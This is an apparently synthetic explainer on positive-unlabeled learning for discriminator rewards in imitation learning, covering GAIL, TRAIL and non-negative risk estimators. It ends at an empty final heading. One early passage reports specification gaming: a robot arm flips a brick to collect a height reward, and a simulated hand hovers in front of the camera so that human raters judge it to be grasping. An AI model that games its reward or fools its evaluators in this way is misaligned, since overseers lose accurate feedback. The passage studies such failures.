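# Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Reward and Safety Models in Imitation

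## Background: learning rewards and constraints from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot, from recorded examples of a task done well. In several modern methods, a classifier compares the agent's behavior with these examples, and the classifier's output becomes the agent's reward. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier to separate good from bad when some examples are known to be good and the rest are of unknown quality. It is relevant to imitation learning because an agent in training produces a great deal of behavior that nobody has graded.

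### Lifting an object

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019), a simulated robot arm had to grasp and lift the banana-shaped object from a tray of four objects.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, how fast they are turning, and where the objects are. A camera image can also serve as the state. The *policy* is a function, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action, here a set of motor commands. Each action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards weighted somewhat less than earlier ones.

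A *rollout* is a record of the agent's behavior under its current policy. Early in training on the lifting task, a rollout shows the arm moving roughly at random above the tray. Much later, many rollouts end with the banana in the air. A *demonstration* is the same kind of record with an expert in control. The expert can be a trained policy instead of a person. Xu and Denil trained a policy on a hand-written reward, recorded 50 of its runs as demonstrations of lifting, and then hid the reward from the agent that had to imitate that policy.

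Most of these systems also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which the training algorithm draws random batches. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) showed how much this reuse can reduce the interaction needed to train a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick. With one training update per step of interaction, only a few of their policies had learned to grasp after a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 300,000 steps. A replay buffer holds experience from many successive policies, so it mixes clumsy early attempts with competent recent ones.

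### Why learn a reward or a constraint at all

A simple reward function for lifting rewards the agent when the object is off the table. Popov and colleagues found that a reward of this kind, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, was enough for grasping alone but not for the longer task of picking up one brick and stacking it on another. Random movement almost never produces a finished stack, so the agent almost never received a reward to learn from. They added rewards for partial progress, so that the agent received 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for a brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the finished stack. They chose the 3 cm rule because they believed a brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

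The rewards produced behavior that nobody wanted. In one case, the arm flipped the brick over. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Popov and colleagues also got grasps that made stacking impossible, and policies that never let go of the brick, because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. A fuller rule for stacking would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the two bricks to line up, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a condition is easy to leave out. Rewards based on brick positions are also harder to use outside a simulator, because a real robot needs extra sensors to measure positions that a simulator provides exactly.

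Learning the reward from data is appealing because people can often recognize or produce a good outcome more easily than they can define one. But a learned reward is still an estimate, and an agent that maximizes it tends to favor behavior whose reward is overestimated. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand whose reward came from human judgments of video. It ended up hovering between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping.

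The case for learning a *safety constraint* is much the same. A constraint marks states that the agent must avoid no matter how much reward it could collect there, such as any state in which the gripper is crushing the tray. Someone who writes the constraint by hand has to foresee every such state, and any harmful state they miss remains permitted. Demonstrations by a careful expert provide some of the missing information, because they pass only through permitted states. But a state absent from all the demonstrations may be forbidden, or the expert may just have had no reason to visit it.

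### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Small errors then carry the agent into states the expert never visited, where the policy is untrained, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward (or its negative, a cost) under which the expert's behavior is optimal, but many of its algorithms must solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) reduces this computation by alternating small updates to a policy with small updates to a classifier, the *discriminator* $D(s)$, whose output lies between 0 and 1.

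With a high $D(s)$ meaning "expert-like", one pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy and collect rollouts.
2. Give every demonstration state the label 1 and every rollout state the label 0, and train the discriminator to predict the labels.
3. Pay the agent, for each state it visited, the reward $r(s) = -\log(1 - D(s))$.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so that it collects more of this reward, then go back to step 1.

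The demonstrations stay fixed throughout. The expert answers no further questions, and the agent never sees the true reward of the task.

The loss for step 2 is ordinary cross-entropy. A *state distribution* is how often a policy visits each state; with $p_E$ for the expert's and $p_A$ for the agent's, the discriminator minimizes

$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_E}[\log D(s)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_A}[\log(1 - D(s))].$$

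The first term is small when the discriminator assigns demonstration states values near 1, and the second is small when it assigns rollout states values near 0. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) averages the same loss over one pooled, shuffled set of examples. With equal amounts of expert and agent data, this version differs from the formula above only by a factor of one half. Santana's discriminator, like Ho and Ermon's, takes state-action pairs as input. Xu and Denil's takes only states, so their method needs no record of the expert's actions.

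Santana illustrates one turn of the loop with made-up scores. The discriminator gives a rollout 0.3. After a policy update, a new rollout gets 0.7, but retraining the discriminator on the new behavior lowers that score to 0.5. The reward formula (with natural logarithms) turns these scores into rewards of about 0.36, 1.20 and 0.69. The reward for the same new behavior therefore fell by more than 40 percent solely because the discriminator changed. Ideally, the process settles when the discriminator can no longer tell the agent's behavior from the expert's. Ho and Ermon proved that, apart from an optional term that favors randomness in the policy, their objective amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the agent's state-action pairs and the expert's. GAIL therefore aims to match the expert, and whether the banana leaves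 the tray matters only indirectly.

On simulated control tasks harder than the classic textbook ones, Ho and Ermon's imitation agents almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. However, training them took about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert from the true reward.

Ho and Ermon's original paper uses the opposite labels. Its discriminator outputs high values for the *agent*, and its policy update lowers the cost $\log D$. Replacing $D$ with $1 - D$ turns the cost into $\log(1 - D)$, and lowering that is the same as raising $-\log(1 - D)$, so the two versions describe the same algorithm. Santana notes that most modern software uses expert = 1 and agent = 0. Papers sometimes mix the two conventions. For example, Xu and Denil print Ho and Ermon's expression for the discriminator's objective next to the reward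 $-\log(1 - D)$, which makes sense only if a high value means expert. It helps to check which class is labeled 1 before comparing formulas across papers.

### Positive-negative and positive-unlabeled data

Step 2 of the loop is a standard case of *positive-negative (PN) learning*, which is binary classification from labeled examples of both classes. Much real data is not labeled this way. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) illustrates this with four medical records, first showing whether each patient truly has diabetes and then showing the records as a hospital might hold them.

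| Age | Diabetes in family | Fatigue | Urination per day | Blurred vision | PN data | PU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | yes | yes | 7 | no | negative | unlabeled |
| 63 | no | yes | 10 | no | positive | positive |
| 49 | no | no | 4 | no | negative | unlabeled |
| 34 | no | yes | 6 | yes | positive | unlabeled |

Hospital records list the diseases doctors have found but rarely the ones a patient does not have, so a missing diagnosis may mean that the patient is healthy or that they never saw a doctor. Such records are *positive-unlabeled (PU) data*, in which some positives are labeled and all other examples, positive or negative, are unlabeled. Like a positive-negative (PN) classifier, a PU classifier must predict whether a new patient has the disease. Treating every unlabeled patient as negative during training would mislabel a 34-year-old with undiagnosed diabetes, for example.

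The "positive" class can be the normal one rather than the rare or alarming one. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) gives the example of anomaly detection, where the labeled examples are normal because anomalies are too scarce to collect. Demonstrations are positive in the same sense, as samples of things going right.

The *class prior*, $\eta$, is the share of the unlabeled data that is positive, which is one third in the table. PU methods rely heavily on this number to estimate how many unlabeled examples are positive, since the individual labels are unknown. However, many authors use "class prior" for the share of positives in the whole population, which is one half in the table.

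### One sample or two

Whether those two shares agree depends on how the data were collected. In the *one-sample* setting, somebody draws a single set of examples and labels some of its positives. The labeled examples are removed, and the rest form the unlabeled set. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a poll that asks a random group of people whether they text while driving. A "yes" is a reliable positive, but a "no" could come from someone who does it and won't admit it. In the *two-sample* setting, which statisticians call case-control sampling, the positives and the unlabeled examples come from separate draws, such as a registry of patients with a disease and a database of the general population.

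Labeling some positives in a single sample removes them from what is left, so the unlabeled remainder has a smaller share of positives than the population. Let $\alpha$ be the share of positives in the whole sample and $f$ the *label frequency*, the share of all positives that carry a label. Out of the whole sample, a fraction $\alpha f$ is labeled and a fraction $\alpha(1 - f)$ is positive but unlabeled, which gives

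$$\eta = \frac{\alpha(1 - f)}{1 - \alpha f} \quad \text{(one sample)}, \qquad \eta = \alpha \quad \text{(two samples)}.$$

In the example of the four patients, $\alpha$ and $f$ are both one half, so the first formula gives $\eta = 1/3$. The difference between $\alpha$ and $\eta$ matters little when few positives are labeled. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, the unlabeled set is still 47 percent positive. At $f = 0.9$ it is only 9 percent positive, and a method that still assumed 50 percent would greatly overestimate the share of positives.

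Bekker and Davis treat the distinction mostly as a technicality, because most methods can handle either setting once someone redoes the derivation. Later work suggests that people often skip that step. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk found many papers that apply two-sample methods to one-sample data. In their comparisons, the choice of formula made a significant difference, especially when at least half of the positives were labeled. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to compare PU algorithms on equal terms. They found that the accuracy of two-sample methods dropped markedly on one-sample data unless the methods corrected for the shift.

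Imitation fits the two-sample setting, which Xu and Denil assume. The demonstrations come from the expert, usually before training starts, and the rollouts come from the agent. Nobody moves good rollouts into the demonstration set. The "general population" is the agent's behavior, and $\eta$ is the share of that behavior that is good. Unlike the share of diabetics in a country, $\eta$ can change a great deal within a single training run.

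Xu and Denil change step 2 of the GAIL loop. GAIL labels the agent's rollouts as negative even after the agent has begun to succeed, whereas Xu and Denil treat them as unlabeled. The demonstrations remain the positive examples, and no example is labeled negative.

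## Why the usual discriminator penalizes an agent that behaves well

When the agent lifts the banana exactly as the expert did, GAIL's label of 0 for that state is a *false negative*, so the training loss counts good behavior as bad. The effect of false negatives on an ideal discriminator is predictable and mostly harmless. This is easy to confuse with the case of a real neural network trained on a few dozen demonstrations, where the effect may be neither.

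### The ideal discriminator

Suppose the discriminator could take any value at each state and had unlimited data from both sources. Its value at one state would then have no effect on its value at another, so the loss could be minimized one state at a time, which is how *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives the optimum. A state $s$ contributes

$$-p_E(s)\log D(s) - p_A(s)\log(1 - D(s))$$

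to the loss. The derivative with respect to $D(s)$ is $-p_E(s)/D(s) + p_A(s)/(1 - D(s))$, and setting it to zero gives

$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_A(s)}.$$

A state that the expert visits three times as often as the agent gets the value 0.75. If the agent visits every state exactly as often as the expert does, the value is 1/2 everywhere. Substituting $D^*$ into the GAIL reward gives

$$r^*(s) = -\log(1 - D^*(s)) = \log\left(1 + \frac{p_E(s)}{p_A(s)}\right),$$

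which tends to $\log 2$, or about 0.69, as the agent approaches the expert.

In an invented example with only two kinds of state, banana in the air and banana on the tray, the expert spends half its time in each.

| Agent's time with banana in the air | $D^*$ in the air | Reward in the air | Reward on the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 3.93 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
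| 80% | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.25 |

The reward for a lifted banana falls from 3.93 to 0.69 although the lift is no worse. In the ideal game this is intended, because policy updates respond to differences between rewards, and the difference disappears only when the agent matches the expert. In the last row the agent holds the banana up more often than the expert did, and a banana on the tray now gets a higher reward than a lifted one. That serves GAIL's aim of matching the expert, but it discourages further lifting. A classifier of success and failure would give a lift the same reward however common lifts became.

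In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) came close to this equilibrium with a simulated humanoid robot. They trained one policy to track recorded human motion and a second to match the states of the first. When both policies had the same amount of random noise in their actions, the discriminator's loss settled near 0.69. In a separate test, they removed the first policy's tracking reward, leaving only its reward for matching the second. That reward stayed at about 0.69, but neither policy could complete the task.

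A discriminator output near 1/2 does not prove that the two sources match. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained a GAIL agent to play Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. The discriminator's accuracy was only 55 to 60 percent, yet the agent played badly and mostly drifted toward the center of the board. It also moved at its speed limit of 1 m/s on nearly every step, while the expert never commanded more than 0.2 m/s. When Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output was always higher for shorter distances, but it ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, so this useful feature had little effect on the reward.

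### Separation by irrelevant features

The more damaging problem arises when the discriminator goes on separating the two sources after the agent has become good. Let a state consist of a part $x$ that matters to the task, such as the height of the banana, and a part $z$ that does not, such as the lighting. If the two parts are independent, and the agent already matches the expert in $x$, the terms for $x$ cancel:

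$$D^*(x, z) = \frac{p_E(x)\,p_E(z)}{p_E(x)\,p_E(z) + p_A(x)\,p_A(z)} = \frac{p_E(z)}{p_E(z) + p_A(z)}.$$

Once the agent behaves like the expert, the only remaining differences between its data and the demonstrations are irrelevant to the task. If the lights were brighter on the day of the demonstrations, even the ideal discriminator would reward brightness, which the agent can't control.

With few demonstrations, the same thing can happen even when $z$ has the same distribution in both sources. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to lift a red block with two other blocks nearby. Each of their 100 human demonstrations started from a different layout, and the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing these layouts. New episodes almost never repeat one, so $D$ and the reward $-\log(1 - D)$ stay close to 0 throughout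 a rollout, whether or not the arm lifts the block. The low reward does harm mainly because it is the same for success and failure.

Two of their tests support this explanation. In the first, they recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified the expert's new demonstrations as the agent's. In the second, they started the agent's training episodes from layouts copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could not use the layout to tell the agent from the expert. The agent then performed much better.

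The discriminator can use the operator's habits as a clue in the same way. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that human demonstrations needed more regularization than synthetic ones, which suggests that a person's idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit.

Żołna et al. and Xu and Denil both expect the problem to worsen as the agent improves. Early in training, an arm waving above the tray is easy to distinguish from a competent one, so the discriminator's reward is informative. As the arm starts to succeed, the relevant features become less useful for telling the agent's behavior from the expert's, and further training can reduce the discriminator's loss only by using irrelevant features.

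Żołna and colleagues also simulated the end point of this process by giving every expert frame a fixed reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. On plain lifting, the agents scored about half as high as those trained with the team's own method. With the two extra blocks in view, they made no progress. The agents that learned something from this reward probably did so because their replay buffer contained demonstrations, the only frames that were rewarded.

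### Forbidding separation of the early frames

The remedy that Żołna and colleagues proposed, called TRAIL after the paper's title, relies on the first 10 frames of each episode. The arm has done almost nothing by then, so any feature that separates the expert's early frames from the agent's must be irrelevant to the task. Let $G$ be the GAIL objective, written so that a higher value means better separation, and let $\hat{s}_E$ and $\hat{s}_A$ be early frames from the two sources. The TRAIL discriminator maximizes

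$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\right] G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A).$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. While the discriminator does worse than chance on early frames, the second term is zero and training proceeds as in GAIL. Once its accuracy reaches one half, the second term pushes it to misclassify those frames, so it stops relying on whatever feature it was using, without anyone having to list the irrelevant features in advance.

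TRAIL also includes *actor early stopping*, which ends an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for 10 consecutive steps. This reduces false negatives because successful states rarely enter the agent's data. To see what the constraint on early frames added, Żołna and colleagues also gave early stopping to a GAIL agent. The scores below are approximate, out of 200, and show the best result in the first 12 hours of training. "Augmentation" means random distortions of the camera images, such as changes to brightness, cropping and rotation.

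| Task | Augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lifting | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lifting, two extra blocks | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lifting, two extra blocks | no | 5 | 10 |

In plain lifting, adding the constraint to augmentation did not improve performance. With the extra blocks, adding it to augmentation turned failure into near-perfect performance, but the constraint without augmentation did not. TRAIL matched the expert on four tasks without deliberate distractions, including stacking and insertion, while ordinary GAIL failed. TRAIL also worked when the gripper's color differed between the demonstrations and the agent's episodes.

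The constraint can remove only differences that are visible at the start of an episode. If an operator always pauses before closing the gripper, for example, the early frames don't contain that clue. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable frames may be hard or impossible to find for some tasks. They also don't change the labels, so any successful state that early stopping lets through is still a negative example.

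### Dropping likely successes from the negatives

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) had already tried to correct the labels. Their agent moved colored blocks around a small grid to follow instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The positive examples were instructions paired with correct final arrangements, and the negatives came from the agent's replay buffer. The agent received a reward of 1 when the discriminator's output exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

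As the agent improves, more of the states in the buffer satisfy their instructions. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by the discriminator's output, discarded the highest-scoring ones as possible successes, and used only the rest as negatives. The best setting kept only the lowest-scoring 25 percent. With it, the agent succeeded in 99.5 percent of episodes, close to the 99.9 percent of an agent that had the true reward and an auxiliary training task. When they kept a larger share, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps, a pattern that a growing number of false negatives would produce.

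The discriminator rarely failed to reward the agent for satisfying the instruction. But when the negatives included too many high-scoring states, it increasingly rewarded arrangements that did not satisfy the instruction. Mislabeling successes as negatives therefore seems to have damaged the classifier as a whole, as well as lowering the value of good states.

The filter is partly circular because the discriminator's own scores determine which negatives it discards. A success that scores low is still labeled negative, while a failure that scores high, the kind of error an agent learns to exploit, is dropped from the training data, so the discriminator's mistake goes uncorrected. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too much may remove the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning the share for each task. Their best performance also took more than 100,000 examples of correct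 arrangements, and with 8,000 the success rate was about 60 percent. Few robotics projects have even 8,000 demonstrations. Xu and Denil regard the filter as a heuristic and replace it with a positive-unlabeled loss.

### Restricting the network

Several other fixes change the discriminator's network but keep GAIL's labels. Xu and Denil list an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the input can reach the discriminator's decision, and two ways to limit the network's capacity. Żołna and colleagues tested one of these two, a very small discriminator on top of a fixed network with random weights. With early stopping, this discriminator beat behavioral cloning on the task with extra blocks but scored clearly below TRAIL. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, failed on the same task.

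Żołna and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose restriction can solve the problem. The discriminator must be able to locate the red block to judge a lift from a camera image. A network that can do that can also locate the other two blocks, and a general penalty on complexity does not indicate which block matters.

### Work since 2025

The problem is still open. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a survey of robot motion imitation, lists *saturation* among the main weaknesses of adversarial methods. A saturated discriminator scores all of the agent's behavior as equally far from the expert's, even as the agent improves. The survey also describes a trade-off in choosing inputs, because the discriminator misses real differences with too few features and quickly overfits with overly complex ones. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025)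 reports unstable rewards in adversarial motion priors (AMP), a popular method related to GAIL that judges short snippets of motion.

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) describes overfitting that occurs when an agent improves too fast. The method adds a supervised imitation term to adversarial training, so the policy soon resembles the expert and the discriminator receives hardly any bad actions. The proposed fix adds noise to the agent's actions before they reach the discriminator, and the noise ranges from large to almost none within each batch. In effect, this supplies some negatives that are correctly labeled.

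Zhang and colleagues trace early saturation partly to the demonstrations. Mapping human motion onto a robot's body can make the feet slide or sink into the floor. A simulated robot cannot reproduce these flaws because of the simulator's physics, so the discriminator can easily use them to tell the demonstrations from the robot's motion. Replacing the recordings with rollouts from the tracking policy gave a smaller gap between the discriminator's scores for the two sources than AMP did on all 12 motion clips, but a lower tracking error on only 7, so a smaller gap did not always mean more accurate imitation. In a test on one running clip, the gap was smallest when the tracking policy's action noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the imitation was most accurate at 0.03.

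Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, reached a similar conclusion when they trained a large robot policy to imitate a stronger one at placing objects on a plate. Their first discriminator reached an accuracy of almost 0.998 within a few steps, and the policy's success rate remained at 25 percent. Weaker discriminator training kept the accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8, but the success rate still did not change. It rose to 69 percent only after they also changed the inputs and the reward, and then raised the policy's learning rate. Discriminator saturation may not have been the main obstacle, though the runs differed in too many ways to isolate one cause.

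Language-model training now uses the same kind of loop. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained small student models to imitate the answers of a teacher, GPT-5 Chat, with a discriminator's score as the reward. They proved that, up to a constant for each prompt, the ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of an answer to that answer's probability among the negatives, which are the student's answers. Because this target shifts with every update of the student, they filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points over using only fresh answers. But a student answer as good as the teacher's still counts as a negative, and reusing old comparisons can keep it as one for many updates.

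## Estimating a classifier's error without negative examples

A classifier's average loss has one part for positive examples and one for negative examples. Demonstrations are enough to estimate the first part. Anyone who knows the class prior $\eta$ can recover the second from unlabeled data by subtraction, without known failures.

### The risk identity

The *risk* of a classifier is its expected loss. Let $R_1(P)$ be the average loss on positive examples when the target is 1, and $R_0(N)$ the average loss on negative examples when the target is 0. If a share $\eta$ of the data is positive, the risk is

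$$R = \eta R_1(P) + (1 - \eta) R_0(N).$$

Unlabeled data are a mixture of the two classes, with distribution $p_U = \eta\, p_P + (1 - \eta)\, p_N$. Suppose we score every unlabeled example against the target 0, whatever it really is. The average loss mixes in the same proportions as the data:

$$R_0(U) = \eta R_0(P) + (1 - \eta) R_0(N).$$

Here $R_0(P)$ is the loss on positive examples scored, wrongly, as negatives. Moving it to the other side gives the negative-class term without any negative examples:

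$$(1 - \eta) R_0(N) = R_0(U) - \eta R_0(P).$$

Substituting this into the risk gives

$$R = \eta R_1(P) + R_0(U) - \eta R_0(P).$$

The *unbiased PU estimator* replaces the three expectations with sample averages and is right on average for any fixed classifier. The derivation uses the same $p_P$ for labeled and unlabeled positives, so it needs the *selected completely at random* (SCAR) assumption that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives.

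In training, the first term raises the discriminator's output on demonstrations. The second lowers it on every rollout state, including the good ones. The third compensates for wrongly lowering the output on good rollout states by raising it on the demonstrations, which stand in for those states.

Counting errors makes the identity easier to check. Suppose 40 of 100 rollout states are good, and a classifier accepts 46 of the 100. It accepts 90 percent of the demonstration states, so it presumably accepts 36 of the 40 good rollout states, and the other 10 it accepts must be bad. With a loss of 1 per error, the negative-class term is $0.46 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.10$. Adding $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ for the good states it misses gives a risk of 0.14, or 14 errors per 100 states, without using any states labeled as bad.

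### Which loss functions work

The first unbiased form appeared in 2014, when du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, used a shortcut. If every example is either right or wrong, then $R_0(P) = 1 - R_1(P)$, and the risk becomes

$$R = 2\eta R_1(P) + R_0(U) - \eta.$$

Up to the constant $\eta$, this is the loss of an ordinary classifier that separates positive from unlabeled data with a weight of $2\eta$ on the positives. Existing software could therefore do PU learning without modification.

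The shortcut holds only for *symmetric* losses, whose values for the two targets always sum to 1. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is not symmetric for confident predictions, so it adds a penalty unrelated to errors. Du Plessis and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. When 90 percent of the unlabeled images were zeros and the rest sevens, the classifier trained with the hinge loss called everything a zero and had an error rate of 9.92 percent. With the ramp loss, which is symmetric, the error rate was 1.78 percent.

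Symmetric losses are not convex, which makes the best classifier harder to find. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) avoided this problem by using different losses for the positive and unlabeled examples. Its *double hinge* loss matched the accuracy of the non-convex method with much less computation.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a discriminator, is not symmetric either, but it works in the full three-term formula. Let $t = \log\frac{D}{1 - D}$ be the network's raw output before it becomes a probability. For a demonstration state, the difference between the losses for the two targets is

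$$-\log D + \log(1 - D) = -t.$$

The demonstrations therefore contribute $-\eta$ times their average raw output. This expression has no lower limit, since a network can always make $t$ larger.

### How a flexible network breaks the estimate

The sigmoid loss is easier to follow because it stays between 0 and 1. It equals $1 - D$ when the target is 1 and $D$ when the target is 0, so $R_0(U)$ and $R_0(P)$ are just the average outputs on rollouts and on demonstrations. Let $\eta = 0.5$, $R_0(U) = 0.30$ and $R_0(P) = 0.90$. The estimated negative-class term is

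$$0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.90 = -0.15.$$

A true risk cannot be negative. If the network gave good rollout states the same average output of 0.90, they alone would contribute 0.45 to $R_0(U)$. An average of 0.30 means that the sample is unusual or, more likely after long training, that the network has memorized the demonstrations and gives new good states much lower scores. In the experiment by Żołna and colleagues, the discriminator that memorized block layouts also gave much lower scores to held-out demonstrations.

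Training then makes the problem worse, because the network can lower the estimate by raising $D$ on the memorized demonstrations and lowering $D$ on all rollouts, good or bad. With the sigmoid loss, the negative-class term can fall to $-0.5$ in this example, and with cross-entropy the estimate can fall without limit.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) reports this failure in a small network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits. Ordinary training used 100 positives and 50 negatives, while PU training used 100 positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The network had more than 500 times as many parameters as the 150 labeled examples in ordinary training. At first, the unbiased estimator gave a lower test risk than ordinary training. Later, its training risk fell below zero and its test risk ended up higher than that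 of ordinary training.

The early advantage agrees with theory. Apart from constants, the sampling error is smaller for PU than for PN learning when

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n_P}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}} < \frac{1 - \eta}{\sqrt{n_N}},$$

where the $n$'s are the numbers of positive, unlabeled and negative examples. With $\eta$ close to one half, the left side is about 0.054 and the right side about 0.071. But the theory also requires a model that is not too flexible. When Kiryo and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, the estimate did not need correcting.

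### The non-negative estimator

Their remedy was to stop the negative-class term from falling below zero. With a slack $\beta \ge 0$, the *non-negative PU estimator* is

$$\tilde{R} = \eta R_1(P) + \max\bigl(-\beta,\; R_0(U) - \eta R_0(P)\bigr).$$

In the example above, $R_1(P) = 0.10$, so the unbiased estimate is $0.05 - 0.15 = -0.10$. With $\beta = 0$, the non-negative estimate is 0.05.

Kiryo and colleagues stated the estimator with $\beta = 0$ and introduced the slack in the training algorithm, where each step uses a small batch. A batch can produce a negative value by chance even if the network has not overfitted, so the slack permits small negative values. If $\beta$ is at least $\eta$ times the maximum possible loss, the limit never applies and the algorithm minimizes the unbiased estimate.

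For each batch, the algorithm computes $r = R_0(U) - \eta R_0(P)$ and then does one of two things:

- If $r \ge -\beta$, it takes an ordinary gradient step to lower the whole unbiased estimate.
- If $r < -\beta$, it sets $\eta R_1(P)$ aside and takes a step that *raises* $r$, with the step size multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1.

The reversed step lowers the scores of the demonstrations in the batch and raises those of the rollouts, which undoes some of the memorization. Applied literally, the formula would instead train the network only through $\eta R_1(P)$ once the maximum equals the constant $-\beta$, because the maximum's gradient is then zero. This would push the demonstration scores up further.

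### Bias and consistency

Clipping can only raise an estimate. Since the unbiased estimator is right on average, the non-negative one is too high on average whenever some samples trigger the clipping. Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow. If the loss is at most 1 and the true negative-class term is at least $a > 0$, the bias of the estimator with $\beta = 0$ is at most

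$$\eta \exp\left(-\frac{2a^2}{\eta^2/n_P + 1/n_U}\right).$$

With $a = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and 50,000 unlabeled examples, 50 positives give a bias of at most about 0.009. With 1,000 positives, the bound is below $10^{-30}$. The formula assumes independent examples, but successive frames of one demonstration are far from independent, so thousands of frames from a few demonstrations are equivalent to far fewer independent examples.

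The estimator is also *consistent*, meaning it approaches the true risk as both samples grow. Its error shrinks at the rate $\eta/\sqrt{n_P} + 1/\sqrt{n_U}$, which is the best possible rate. Despite its bias, it has a lower mean squared error than the unbiased estimator under some further conditions, including a symmetric loss and many more unlabeled than positive examples.

These results apply to a classifier chosen in advance. For a classifier trained on the same data, Kiryo and colleagues proved a bound with an extra term for the model's flexibility. That term shrinks with more data for linear models of limited size, but may not for a model that can fit almost anything. The evidence for using the estimator with large networks is therefore mostly experimental.

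### The 2017 experiments

Kiryo and colleagues compared PN learning with both PU estimators on four datasets, using 1,000 labeled positives for each and all the training data as the unlabeled set. The networks had 5 to 13 layers, $\beta$ was 0, and they averaged each comparison over 10 random samplings. They also tested the non-negative method with wrong values of $\eta$, from 0.8 to 1.2 times the true value.

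| Dataset | Positive / negative class | True $\eta$ | Negatives for PN | Best $\eta$ to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even / odd digits | 0.49 | about 270 | the true value |
| epsilon | the dataset's own two classes | 0.50 | 250 | 1.1 × true |
| 20 Newsgroups | two groups of discussion topics | 0.44 | about 405 | 1.1 × true |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicles / animals | 0.40 | about 560 | 1.2 × true |

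The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four datasets, and the non-negative one fixed the problem. It also beat PN learning on three of them and roughly equaled it on 20 Newsgroups. But this comparison depends on the small number of negatives, which Kiryo and colleagues set with a formula that should in theory favor PU learning when unlabeled data are plentiful. The result shows that a large unlabeled set can be more useful than a few hundred labeled negatives, but not whether this holds when negatives are also plentiful.

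Surprisingly, setting the prior $\eta$ somewhat above its true value gave the best results on three datasets. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a larger $\eta$ makes the subtraction larger, so the limit takes effect sooner and keeps training further from the overfitting of the unbiased estimator. Setting the prior too low did more harm than setting it too high. None of these runs used slack, which may have contributed to the pattern.

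### The estimators today

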